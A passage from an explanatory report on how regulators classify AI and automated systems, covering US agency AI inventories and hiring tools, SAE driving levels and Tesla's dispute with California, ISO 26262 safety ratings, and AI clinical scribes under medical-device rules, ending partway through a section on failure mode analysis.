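A rating can be challenged only if the use appears in the inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Internal Revenue Service had left out several AI tools that officials said it had contracted to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the service's entries also lacked an explanation of how the AI would benefit the agency. GAO (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026. Officials could not determine why earlier ones were missing, and cited poor documentation and staff turnover. GAO had earlier reviewed 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 correct their inventories.

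Agencies may also withhold entries or details where the law allows it, and FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department acknowledges doing so. OMB does not let agencies withhold information to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of law. Brookings found that more than 85% of the published high-impact entries for AI in deployment initially lacked some required information about safeguards.

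Some of this improved around the April deadline. The VA filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. NASA told FedScoop that it had assessed the impact of every use, and that three it had first considered potentially high-impact did not meet the criteria. It also said that strict spaceflight safety standards keep most of its AI in research. The VA's record suggests that agencies don't always give themselves the lowest rating available.

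### What "principal basis" means in hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has since explained how it would apply the test. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM director Kupor (2026) urges agencies to use more AI and assesses common uses separately. The assessments are OPM's views, and each agency still makes its own determination.

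| Use of AI | Usually not high-impact if |
|---|---|
| Draft job criteria and interview questions | Officials revise the draft and validate it against the job's real duties |
| Screen CVs for minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and decides on that basis |
| Score or rank applicants | Each score traces to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and an official reviews and certifies the result |
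| Analyse completed hiring rounds | The results don't feed a decision about an individual |

Scoring applicants is high-risk under the EU's rules whatever the recruiter does afterwards. Under OPM's reading, the same software can be high-impact or not, depending on how officials use it. This is more precise than New York's comparison of weights, because OPM examines the actual basis for the decision. If officials approve the AI's output without independently reviewing the application, Kupor wants the agency to treat the use as high-impact, even if its procedures call for human review.

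It is hard to prove that a review was independent. OPM requires the official's reasons to rest on the application, but an official who has already seen the AI's summary can write such reasons while following the AI's advice. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests this is a real danger. OPM also lets officials check "in summary form" how scores were derived, so someone could certify a thousand scores without reading every application. OPM does not ask agencies to check whether officials are following the AI by comparing them with a group who can't see its output.

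Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her criterion would cover the scholarship scorer, the visa search and the tool that extracts data about separated families. It would also cover many harmless converters, and agencies would then have to test them, assess their impact and offer appeals. Publishing short justifications for low ratings would take much less work, and M-25-21 already requires this for uses on its list.

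## Driver assistance and the levels of driving automation

A driving feature's rating, like OPM's rating of hiring software, depends on what a human has to do. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving features into six levels by how much of the driving they leave to a person. SAE wrote the levels as a shared vocabulary, not as a measure of safety, but California uses them to decide which cars need a permit for automated driving. A carmaker that describes its feature as Level 2 instead of Level 3 therefore avoids several duties.

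### What the six levels measure

The table summarises a chart by SAE (2021), with typical examples.

| Level | What the feature does | What the person in the driver's seat must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drive, and supervise constantly | Lane centring with adaptive cruise control |
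| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | Take over when the feature asks | Automated driving in traffic jams |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | Nothing while the feature is on | Driverless taxi in one city |
| 5 | Drives under all conditions | Nothing while the feature is on | Driverless taxi anywhere |

The most important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals, according to PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From Level 3 upwards, the feature is driving while it is on. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can have a Level 2 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking.

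A feature's level depends on the role its designers gave the driver, whether or not drivers keep to it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* gives the example of someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver, and the feature is still Level 1.

The same principle applies to prototypes. *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), by the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman, quotes SAE's rule that a feature's level depends on its "production design intent". A feature meant for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 during road tests, even if it drives badly and a test driver has to watch it constantly.

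Outsiders can't determine a feature's design intent by examining the car. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, which sets out a method for classifying features, notes that a correct classification requires the manufacturer's description of proper use. The manufacturer therefore supplies the main evidence for how its own feature is classified, much as a provider does when it states a system's intended purpose under the EU's AI Act.

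### Tesla's letters to California

In October 2020 Tesla first released "Autosteer on City Streets", part of the package it sold as Full Self-Driving, to a limited group of employees and customers. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2021), the feature drives to a chosen destination, responds to stop signs and traffic lights, and turns at junctions.

Tesla then told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in two letters why it did not consider these cars autonomous. In the November letter, quoted in Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021), it listed things the feature could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones and debris on the road. In the December letter, according to The Deep Dive, Tesla said it did not expect improvements that would shift the whole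 driving task to the system, so the final release would "continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature.

According to a California DMV (2021) memo about a call in March 2021, the pilot's 824 cars, 71 of them driven by people who did not work for Tesla, had covered about 153,000 miles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had been predicting Level 5 by the end of the year. A Tesla engineer told the DMV that this did not match "engineering reality". The engineer also said that higher levels would require one or two million miles per driver intervention, which is at least six times the distance the whole pilot had driven.

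The Level 2 label spared Tesla several duties. California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and only a manufacturer's employees, contractors or designees may do the testing. Waymo, Zoox and others used professionally trained test drivers and reported every crash and every "disengagement", a moment when a human had to take over from the software. GovTech's *DMV Remains Mum on Safety Probe of Self-Driving Teslas* (2022) lists these duties. Both kinds of report were public. Tesla also tracked disengagements in its pilot, and its engineer used that word on the call, but the company did not have to publish them.

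### Was the feature really Level 2?

Tesla had a good argument under the rules of the time. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) excluded driver assistance that could not, "singularly or in combination", sustain driving without constant control or active monitoring by a person. Tesla told its customers to watch the road, and the feature plainly needed them to. The DMV agreed after its own test rides and advice from the University of California, Berkeley. Hawkins reports in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos* that, at a demonstration in November 2020, the DMV found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own".

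The problem with a capability test is that worse software gets a lower rating. The maker of a car that failed to detect construction zones had to file fewer reports with the state than a competitor whose car handled them well, although the first car was probably more dangerous with an inattentive driver.

SAE's test of design intent avoids this, and Widen and Koopman used it to argue that the feature was Level 4. Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla also called its customers beta testers, which suggests they were supervising an unfinished product. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2021) likewise compared Tesla's instructions to these customers with the role California law gives test drivers, which is to monitor the car and be ready to take over.

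Widen and Koopman also wrote in JURIST that they had found no unambiguous statement from Tesla that the beta was Level 2. But the DMV's memo contains such a statement from Tesla's staff, who called the feature "firmly in L2". The December letter is also direct evidence of design intent, at least for City Streets, because it concerned the final product as well as the prototype. However, Tesla described one intent to the regulator and another to its customers, and SAE's rule doesn't specify which description counts. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter because they require a vendor's materials to be consistent.

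In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was "revisiting" its decision. It cited software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of other experts. Months later it would not say when it would reach a result, and it does not appear to have announced a result since. Steven Shladover, an engineer in the Berkeley group that had advised the DMV, told the Los Angeles Times that Tesla had made clear that its design intent was autonomous driving. He added that his group had given technical advice, not a legal opinion.

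### Federal crash reports cover Level 2

NHTSA closed part of the gap in June 2021 by ordering manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 feature or a more automated system had been on within 30 seconds of the impact. Classifying a feature as Level 2 therefore did not exempt its maker from reporting these crashes.

The reports have led to investigations. In one opened in 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about four reported crashes and wrote that drivers may not have known that they were responsible for choosing suitable conditions for the system. The Level 2 rating depends on drivers fulfilling that human role. The same weakness had led Tesla to recall cars with Autosteer in December 2023, going back to the 2012 model year, under the heading "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse" (NHTSA, 2024). The recall did not change the feature's level, because SAE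 counts a neglectful driver as a driver.

The federal order did not replace California's rules. It did not require a permit or trained test drivers, and it collected only crash reports, so a customer who took the wheel in time to prevent a crash left no public record.

### The marketing case and the new definition

California had more success challenging Tesla's advertising. The DMV began investigating it in May 2021, filed formal accusations in November 2023, and put its case to an administrative law judge in July 2025. The judge found the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the finding that the name Autopilot followed a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity".

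The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty, as it announced on 16 December in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already switched to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and it kept both licences.

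Tesla is still contesting the finding. In a complaint dated 13 February, it asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the order, arguing that the DMV never proved that consumers were misled (Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). In a separate private case, a federal appeals court ruled in October 2026 that California customers could not sue as a class. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court ruled this way because the customers had not proved that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether the statement was false.

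The case against Tesla's marketing depended on its cars offering only driver assistance. The DMV called the advertising false because the cars could not operate autonomously when the advertisements appeared and still could not in December 2025. Tesla had made the same point in its defence against the permit rules. The remedy changed the product's name but not how it drives. The new name could still reduce the risk somewhat if drivers who read "Supervised" pay more attention.

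New rules, approved on 28 April 2026, give the California DMV a stronger basis for rating a feature itself. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one that is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3 to 5. The DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle meets this definition, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. A car can still count as an autonomous test vehicle when a person monitors it, and the rules no longer contain the old exclusion for driver assistance.

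Tesla could still find an argument in the wording. Another sentence of the definition requires that the vehicle "is capable of operating" without a person's control or monitoring, and doesn't mention design goals. The DMV's first draft included the goal in that sentence too. Read strictly, the final version might exclude a prototype that is too unreliable to drive alone. The DMV does not appear to have reclassified Tesla's supervised feature by early December 2026.

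California has since dropped one of the duties that Tesla avoided, disengagement reporting, for all companies. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the California DMV explains that the reports included routine and precautionary interventions and gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.

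### ISO 26262 rates hazardous events

The SAE level doesn't show what could go wrong, so engineers who design a braking system use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Under this standard, they rate each hazardous event, which is a malfunction combined with a driving situation. For example, they rate unintended braking in an empty car park separately from unintended braking on a motorway.

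The manufacturer's analysts give each event three scores:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
- exposure, from E0 to E4, where E4 means that the situation takes up more than 10% of average driving time;
- controllability, from C0 to C3, where C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%.

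A table in the standard converts the scores into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the least demanding to D for the most. If no score is zero, adding the three scores gives the same answer as the table. A total of 10 is D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower total needs only ordinary quality management.

If a fault makes a car brake hard at 120 km/h with nothing in front of it, a car behind could hit it at high speed, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. The rating then depends on whether the driver can cancel the braking in time or the driver behind can react to it.

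| Assumption about the event | Scores | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90% would avoid a crash | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | D |
| At least 90%, but fewer than 99%, would | S3, E4, C2 | 9 | C |
| At least 99% would | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | B |
| Fewer than 90% would, but the event covers only rain with a lorry close behind | S3, E2, C3 | 8 | B |

The first three rows describe the same brakes. If the analysts assume an alert driver with a foot near the accelerator, they can argue for C2 and lower the event's rating from D to C, even though the system is no safer. The permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures then rises tenfold, from one per 100 million hours to one per 10 million. Capping the force and duration of automatic braking could justify the lower rating, because more drivers would then be able to cope.

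The evidence for such an assumption can be thin. An annex to the standard describes a test in which 20 drivers face the situation. If all 20 cope, the test supports a controllability of about 85%, because if the true share were 85%, all 20 would succeed only

0.85^20 ≈ 0.039, or 3.9%

of the time. With a true share of 90% the figure is 12%, so a perfect result doesn't rule out that the share is slightly below the C2 threshold. Showing 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and showing 99% takes 299. Volunteers in a test may also be more alert than customers who have used a Level 2 feature for months.

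The last row shows how a narrower unit can lower a rating. Rain with a lorry close behind makes up a small part of all driving, so exposure falls to E2. An analyst who divided motorway driving into enough such situations could rate each one B or lower, although the car would brake as often as before. To prevent this, ISO 26262 requires analysts to make sure that the level of detail in their list of situations doesn't inappropriately lower the ASIL, and it requires someone independent of the team to review the analysis.

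The standard covers only malfunctions, which leaves a gap that matters for AI. A camera system can mistake a bridge's shadow for an obstacle while every part works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards but does not assign ASILs.

### When two level B parts can replace one at level D

Developing software to level D is expensive, so ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a requirement between redundant parts, which is called ASIL decomposition. A level D requirement may become two level B requirements, or one at C and one at A. If A to D are numbered 1 to 4, the parts' levels always add up to the original.

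In the braking example, the level D requirement is that the car must not brake hard unless there is an obstacle ahead. One program looks for obstacles with a camera and requests braking. A second program checks the radar and blocks the request if it finds no obstacle. Each must be able to prevent unintended braking by itself, so a fault in either one is harmless while the other works.

The parts must also be sufficiently independent. To show this, engineers look for any single cause that could make both fail, such as a fault in a shared power supply, processor, sensor or software library, or a mistake in a specification that both teams followed. They also look for ways a failure of one part could spread to the other. They must show that the design removes or controls each plausible cause. Running two copies of the same program doesn't protect against a programming error, because both copies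 contain it.

A small shared cause can undo most of the benefit. Suppose that each program wrongly reports an obstacle at one bridge in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both are wrong together at one bridge in a million. Now suppose that the second program uses the camera instead of the radar, and that 5% of each program's errors come from low sun shining into the lens. Both then fail together at a rate of at least

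0.05 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000,

which is 50 times as often. Separate development teams do not guarantee independence either. In a well-known experiment from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program through a million tests, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Two neural networks trained on the same pictures could easily share a blind spot too.

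After decomposition, engineers write the new level as B(D) to show that it came from level D. They still have to integrate and test the combined parts to level D, and the limit on random hardware failures doesn't change. They must also check that the decomposition doesn't create another hazard, since a radar program that can block braking might block it when a real obstacle is ahead.

Splitting lowers risk here because either part is enough to prevent the harm. In most software pipelines, the parts form a chain, and a fault in any of them can cause the harm. An applicant can lose an interview if either the CV converter or the scoring model makes a mistake. If each part goes wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of two fails about 4% of the time, while a redundant pair fails 0.04% of the time. A vendor that sells the converter and the scorer separately has added no safeguard,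 whatever rating each product gets. The carmakers' rule is stricter than the EU's draft rule on split systems. To earn a lower rating under the carmakers' rule, the vendor would have to add something that catches the converter's mistakes, such as a second program that reads the original file and compares the results.

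## AI note-taking in clinics and the definition of a medical device

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the patient's record for the doctor to check. Many scribes do more, and some suggest diagnoses or order tests. Regulators in the US and Britain look at what each function is for. If a function makes the software a medical device, the software's maker must meet device safety rules. Those rules don't apply to functions that count as paperwork, even though other doctors may later rely on the record.

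### Five functions, three sets of rules

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has been tired and thirsty for weeks. An AI scribe could transcribe the conversation, summarise it, suggest clinical codes (standard labels for conditions, used in records and billing), propose diagnoses and tests, or order the tests itself.

| Function | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
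| Transcribe | Very probably not a device | Not a device | Very probably not a device |
| Summarise | Usually not a device | Not a device if it adds no clinical suggestions | Arguable; probably class IIa or higher if it is a device |
| Suggest codes | Not a device if the codes are for billing | Not a device if it only matches terms that someone said | Probably not a device if the codes are for billing |
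| Propose diagnoses or tests | Not a device if it meets four conditions | Device, often class IIa | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Order tests without review | Device | Device | Device, class IIa or higher |

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several software functions from the US legal definition of a device. *Step 2* of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) online guide explains the exclusion for administrative support, which includes processing "claims or billing information" and so should cover billing codes. Another exclusion covers software that stores, transfers, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, under certain conditions. For example, health professionals or people they supervise must have created or reviewed the records. A plain transcript doesn't fit either exclusion perfectly, but typing up a conversation has no medical purpose of its own.

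A third exclusion, for clinical decision support, matters most for scribes that give advice. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out its four conditions, all of which a function must meet:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or body sensors.
2. It works with medical information of the kind that professionals exchange when they discuss a patient.
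3. It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

The guidance doesn't mention scribes, but its examples include much of what they do. Patient summaries, sets of orders to choose from and lists of next steps after a visit can all meet the third condition. A scribe that offered the doctor three possible explanations for tiredness and thirst, with the evidence for each, might therefore not be a device. If it used its microphone to diagnose bronchitis from the sound of a cough, it would be a device, because it would be analysing a signal.

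The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change can cover software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but the FDA still supervises urgent uses, such as predicting a heart attack in the next 24 hours.

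The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends explaining which data the software uses, how its developers built and tested it, and how its logic applies to the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that lists follow-up options after a mammogram is a device because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the factors behind its recommendations. Its vendor could apparently avoid device status by explaining the same recommendations better. That would make patients safer if doctors used the explanations to catch mistakes. But the FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong suggestion more convincing.

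The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) gives nine examples of AI scribes. The first five are not medical devices. They transcribe, summarise, organise information into fields, suggest codes, and draft letters or discharge summaries. In each case a clinician reviews the output, and the software isn't meant to add clinical advice.

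The MHRA distinguishes between explicit and implicit information when a scribe suggests codes. The scribe may suggest the code for type 2 diabetes if the doctor says "type 2 diabetes", but if it suggests that code because the patient is tired and thirsty, it has in effect made a diagnosis. Reminders are harder to classify. The MHRA lets an administrative scribe point out potentially missing data. This clearly covers a blank allergy field, but a reminder that the doctor hasn't asked about weight loss comes close to clinical advice.

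The other four examples are devices. One drafts a report and suggests diagnoses with little or no reasoning, so it would probably also fail the FDA's fourth condition. Another offers optional "generated insights" that include diagnoses and treatments. The MHRA classifies it as a device because of what it suggests, whether or not the suggestions come with an explanation. In the US, the same feature could fall outside the definition if the explanation were good enough.

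Britain sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices certify the product themselves, while devices in class IIa and above need certification by an outside body. An AI scribe should be class IIa if it estimates the probability of a disease and doctors are meant to rely on that estimate when choosing treatment.

The EU is stricter about software once it counts as a device. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A summariser may escape the rule if it has no medical purpose, but otherwise it is hard to argue for class I, because doctors use summaries to make decisions. Class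 IIa devices also need an outside assessment, and that requirement makes their AI high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so the same scribe could be classified differently in Belfast and Liverpool.

### The international grid

In 2014, regulators from several countries tried to create a common scale for software through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum. Their grid assigns software to a category based on how important its information is and how serious the patient's condition is, with Category IV having the highest impact.

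| What the information does | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate and timely treatment is vital to prevent death or lasting disability. Software "drives" management if it helps a doctor reach a diagnosis or decide whom to treat first. It "informs" management if it gathers relevant information or lists options without prompting immediate action.

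Proposing diagnoses for a doctor to review belongs in the middle row of the grid, and summarising belongs in the bottom row, if it belongs on the grid at all. For a sore throat, both functions are in category I. For chest pain that might be a heart attack, the suggested diagnosis rises to category III and the summary to category II. A summary for a sicker patient can therefore be rated higher than a suggested diagnosis for a less sick one.

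A scribe in general practice records consultations about both sore throats and chest pain. The forum gives such a product the highest category that its stated purpose covers, so the summariser would be in category II and the diagnostic function in category III. Under EU guidance that links Rule 11 to the grid, these correspond to classes IIa and IIb, although the rule's wording could support class III where a wrong decision might cause death.

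But the grid applies only to software that is already a medical device. A summariser that the MHRA considers administrative gets no category, even if it summarises consultations about chest pain. The FDA still refers developers to the grid, after the same first test of whether the software is a medical device.

The FDA is considering a similar scheme for generative AI and published a discussion paper on it in August (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Covington (2026), the proposed framework would assess a function by what it does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. That would suit a scribe well, since it separates drafting an order from placing one. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two-part structure but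 wants functions outside the legal definition of a device to stay outside the framework.

### Where the errors arise

Errors can begin with transcription. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions included harmful content, such as violence or false associations. The recordings were not of medical consultations, and newer recognisers may do better. Still, a summariser that receives only the transcript can't check it against the audio to detect invented sentences.

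*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of errors in summaries. Some of the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes an AI scribe. The researchers tried 18 ways of generating notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and doctors checked the resulting 450 notes sentence by sentence. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

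| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of inventions) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (17% of omissions) |

An invention was more likely to be serious than an omission, but omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors. Together there were 370 major errors in 450 notes, or

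370 / 450 ≈ 0.82 per note.

The average includes early set-ups that the team later improved, so it is probably too high for a finished product. By giving the model better instructions, the team reduced major errors to below the rates that earlier studies reported for human note-takers.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes written by an AI scribe and by a doctor for each of 97 recorded outpatient visits in five specialties. Two specialists reviewed each pair without knowing which note was which. They found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough but less succinct and less consistent, and preferred them somewhat more often. The doctors worked from recordings and hadn't met the patients, so their notes may differ from those they write in clinic.

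Both studies tested summarising, which the MHRA treats as administrative, and the first shows that summarising can produce harmful errors. Neither compared it with proposing diagnoses, so they can't show which function causes more harm. Errors in a summary can also affect the diagnoses proposed if the diagnostic function reads it. If the summary leaves out the patient's thirst, the software may not propose diabetes, even though its medical reasoning is sound.

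US law partly allows for this. When a product mixes device and non-device functions, the FDA reviews only the device functions, but it can consider how the others affect them. It can therefore consider whether an omission in a summary leads the software to suggest a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor reads the same summary and makes the same mistake herself, there may be no device function to review.

Much depends on the doctor's check of the summary. Omissions are harder to catch than invented symptoms because nothing on the page points to them. If a patient says she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets and the summary leaves this out, her own doctor may remember it, but a hospital doctor who reads the record six months later has no way to know. The failure mode analysis of discharge summaries in the next section covers this kind of error in more detail.

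Evidence from everyday use is thin. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals in August 2026 and expects to publish its report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that adoption is accelerating while the effects on safety are not fully understood. HSSIB also doubts that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents are mature enough to pick up new risks. Makers of medical devices must by law report serious incidents to the MHRA, but that duty doesn't cover scribes that aren't medical devices.

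### How a product crosses the line

The simplest way to change a product's classification is to add a function. If a vendor adds a button that suggests diagnoses to its summariser, the product becomes a medical device under the MHRA's reasoning. If the vendor removes the button, the product can go back to being administrative. That reclassification is fair, because the software no longer gives the advice. But patients remain just as exposed to omissions in the summary, and the device rules would no longer protect them.

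A sentence of advertising can have the same effect. Two of the MHRA's examples are summarisers with identical functions. One is administrative, while the other is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". British guidance counts a claim to support a clinician's diagnostic work as direct diagnosis, so this claim might even put the summariser in class IIa, which requires outside certification. Deleting the claim would take the summariser out of the device rules without changing its error rate, and would reduce risk only if the claim had made doctors trust the notes more.

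The MHRA does not accept a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the vendor makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. In the MHRA's "generated insights" example, the product is a medical device despite several disclaimers, because the vendor designed and promoted a feature that proposes diagnoses.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that users may prompt a scribe to produce output beyond its classification, even without meaning to. For example, a doctor who types "what have I missed?" into a summariser may receive a list of possible diagnoses. According to the MHRA, misuse and unintended output don't by themselves change a product's intended purpose, so the summariser can remain administrative. Its maker is still expected to design it to stay within that purpose, and NHS England wants guardrails against such requests. The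 product's regulatory status therefore depends largely on its description, even though the effectiveness of its guardrails is a better guide to its risk.

Australia has the clearest evidence of AI scribes that meet the definition of a medical device but aren't registered as one. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), distinguishes administrative scribes from devices in much the same way as the MHRA. A scribe is administrative if it only records, transcribes and translates conversations without adding clinical content that the health professional didn't state. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that when the TGA examined 12 scribes, eight had functions that met the definition of a device, and no supplier had registered its product as one. The suppliers had relied on disclaimers instead. The sample is small, but eight is too many to attribute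 to a few unusual vendors. In August, after a year of talks with suppliers, the agency announced that it was moving to enforcement (*TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, The Medical Republic, 2026).

Many AI scribes in England changed status in June 2025 without being modified, when NHS England told health organisations that any scribe that produced summaries needed at least class I medical device status, as Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* reports. That November, researchers found 118 scribes marketed to UK clinicians, of which only nine explicitly claimed to be class I devices, according to *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*. Many vendors were probably ignoring the requirement, though some of the other 109 scribes may only have transcribed, and others may have had a status they didn't advertise.

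In July 2026 the MHRA's guidance put plain summarisers outside the device rules, and NHS England adopted the same position. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes the guidance as a clarification of existing law rather than a change in the MHRA's approach. NHS buyers, though, no longer have to insist on class I status for a product that only summarises.

### Why regulators and makers put it there

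The MHRA mainly argues that useful documentation is not the same as medical advice. It compares a scribe with software that reproduces a medical textbook digitally. A doctor may use the book to make a diagnosis, but the software only copies it. The comparison works for transcription, where the right output is whatever people said. It is much weaker for summarising, because a summariser decides what to leave out, and most of the major errors in Asgari and colleagues' study were omissions.

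A better argument for the line is that the doctor was in the room. She can compare the draft with her own memory, whereas a doctor who receives an unexpected diagnosis may not know how the software reached it. Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so delaying a scribe that saves them time has disadvantages for patients too. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders, mentions both the time that scribes can free for extra appointments and the need for users to approve every output before anyone relies on it. These aims conflict because a doctor who checks each note thoroughly saves less time.

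Regulators also want a line that vendors can apply without consulting them. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said the agency was listing which functions are devices "in order to remove ambiguity" (HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026)). In the US, the reasons were more openly deregulatory. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying that the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA made the revisions without first asking for public comment.

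Australian software vendors welcomed clearer rules as long as these didn't stifle innovation, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*. In the US, Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it added conditions with no clear basis in the law and held back useful software. Their complaint about legal authority is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the software is safe.

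In England, suppliers and users of an AI scribe have safety duties even if the scribe isn't a medical device. The DCB0129 standard requires suppliers of digital health products to assess the products' clinical safety, and DCB0160 requires the organisations that use them to keep a log of hazards and plan how to monitor them. NHS England also wants regular audits of the notes. Its national registry of suppliers offers less protection, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England only checks that their submissions are complete. A hospital that wants to know how often its scribe leaves out something important will have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings, or pay someone else to do it.

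## Failure mode analysis of AI-written clinical summaries

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) helps a hospital decide which errors in its AI-written notes to fix first. It rates each failure mode separately, and one summariser can have a dozen or more. Regulators look at a much larger unit, the software function, when they decide whether clinical software is a medical device.

The US military wrote down the method of failure mode analysis in 1949, and Ford brought it into car manufacturing in the 1970s, according to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide for AI developers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Hospitals have used the method since the early 1990s.

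### The procedure

Suppose that a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what to do next. An FMEA of this process would run as follows:

1. The hospital gathers a team from the professions that take part in the process.
2. The team maps the steps. Software collects the patient's records, the model drafts the summary, a hospital doctor checks and signs it, and the family doctor acts on it.
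3. The team lists the ways each step can fail, with their causes and effects.
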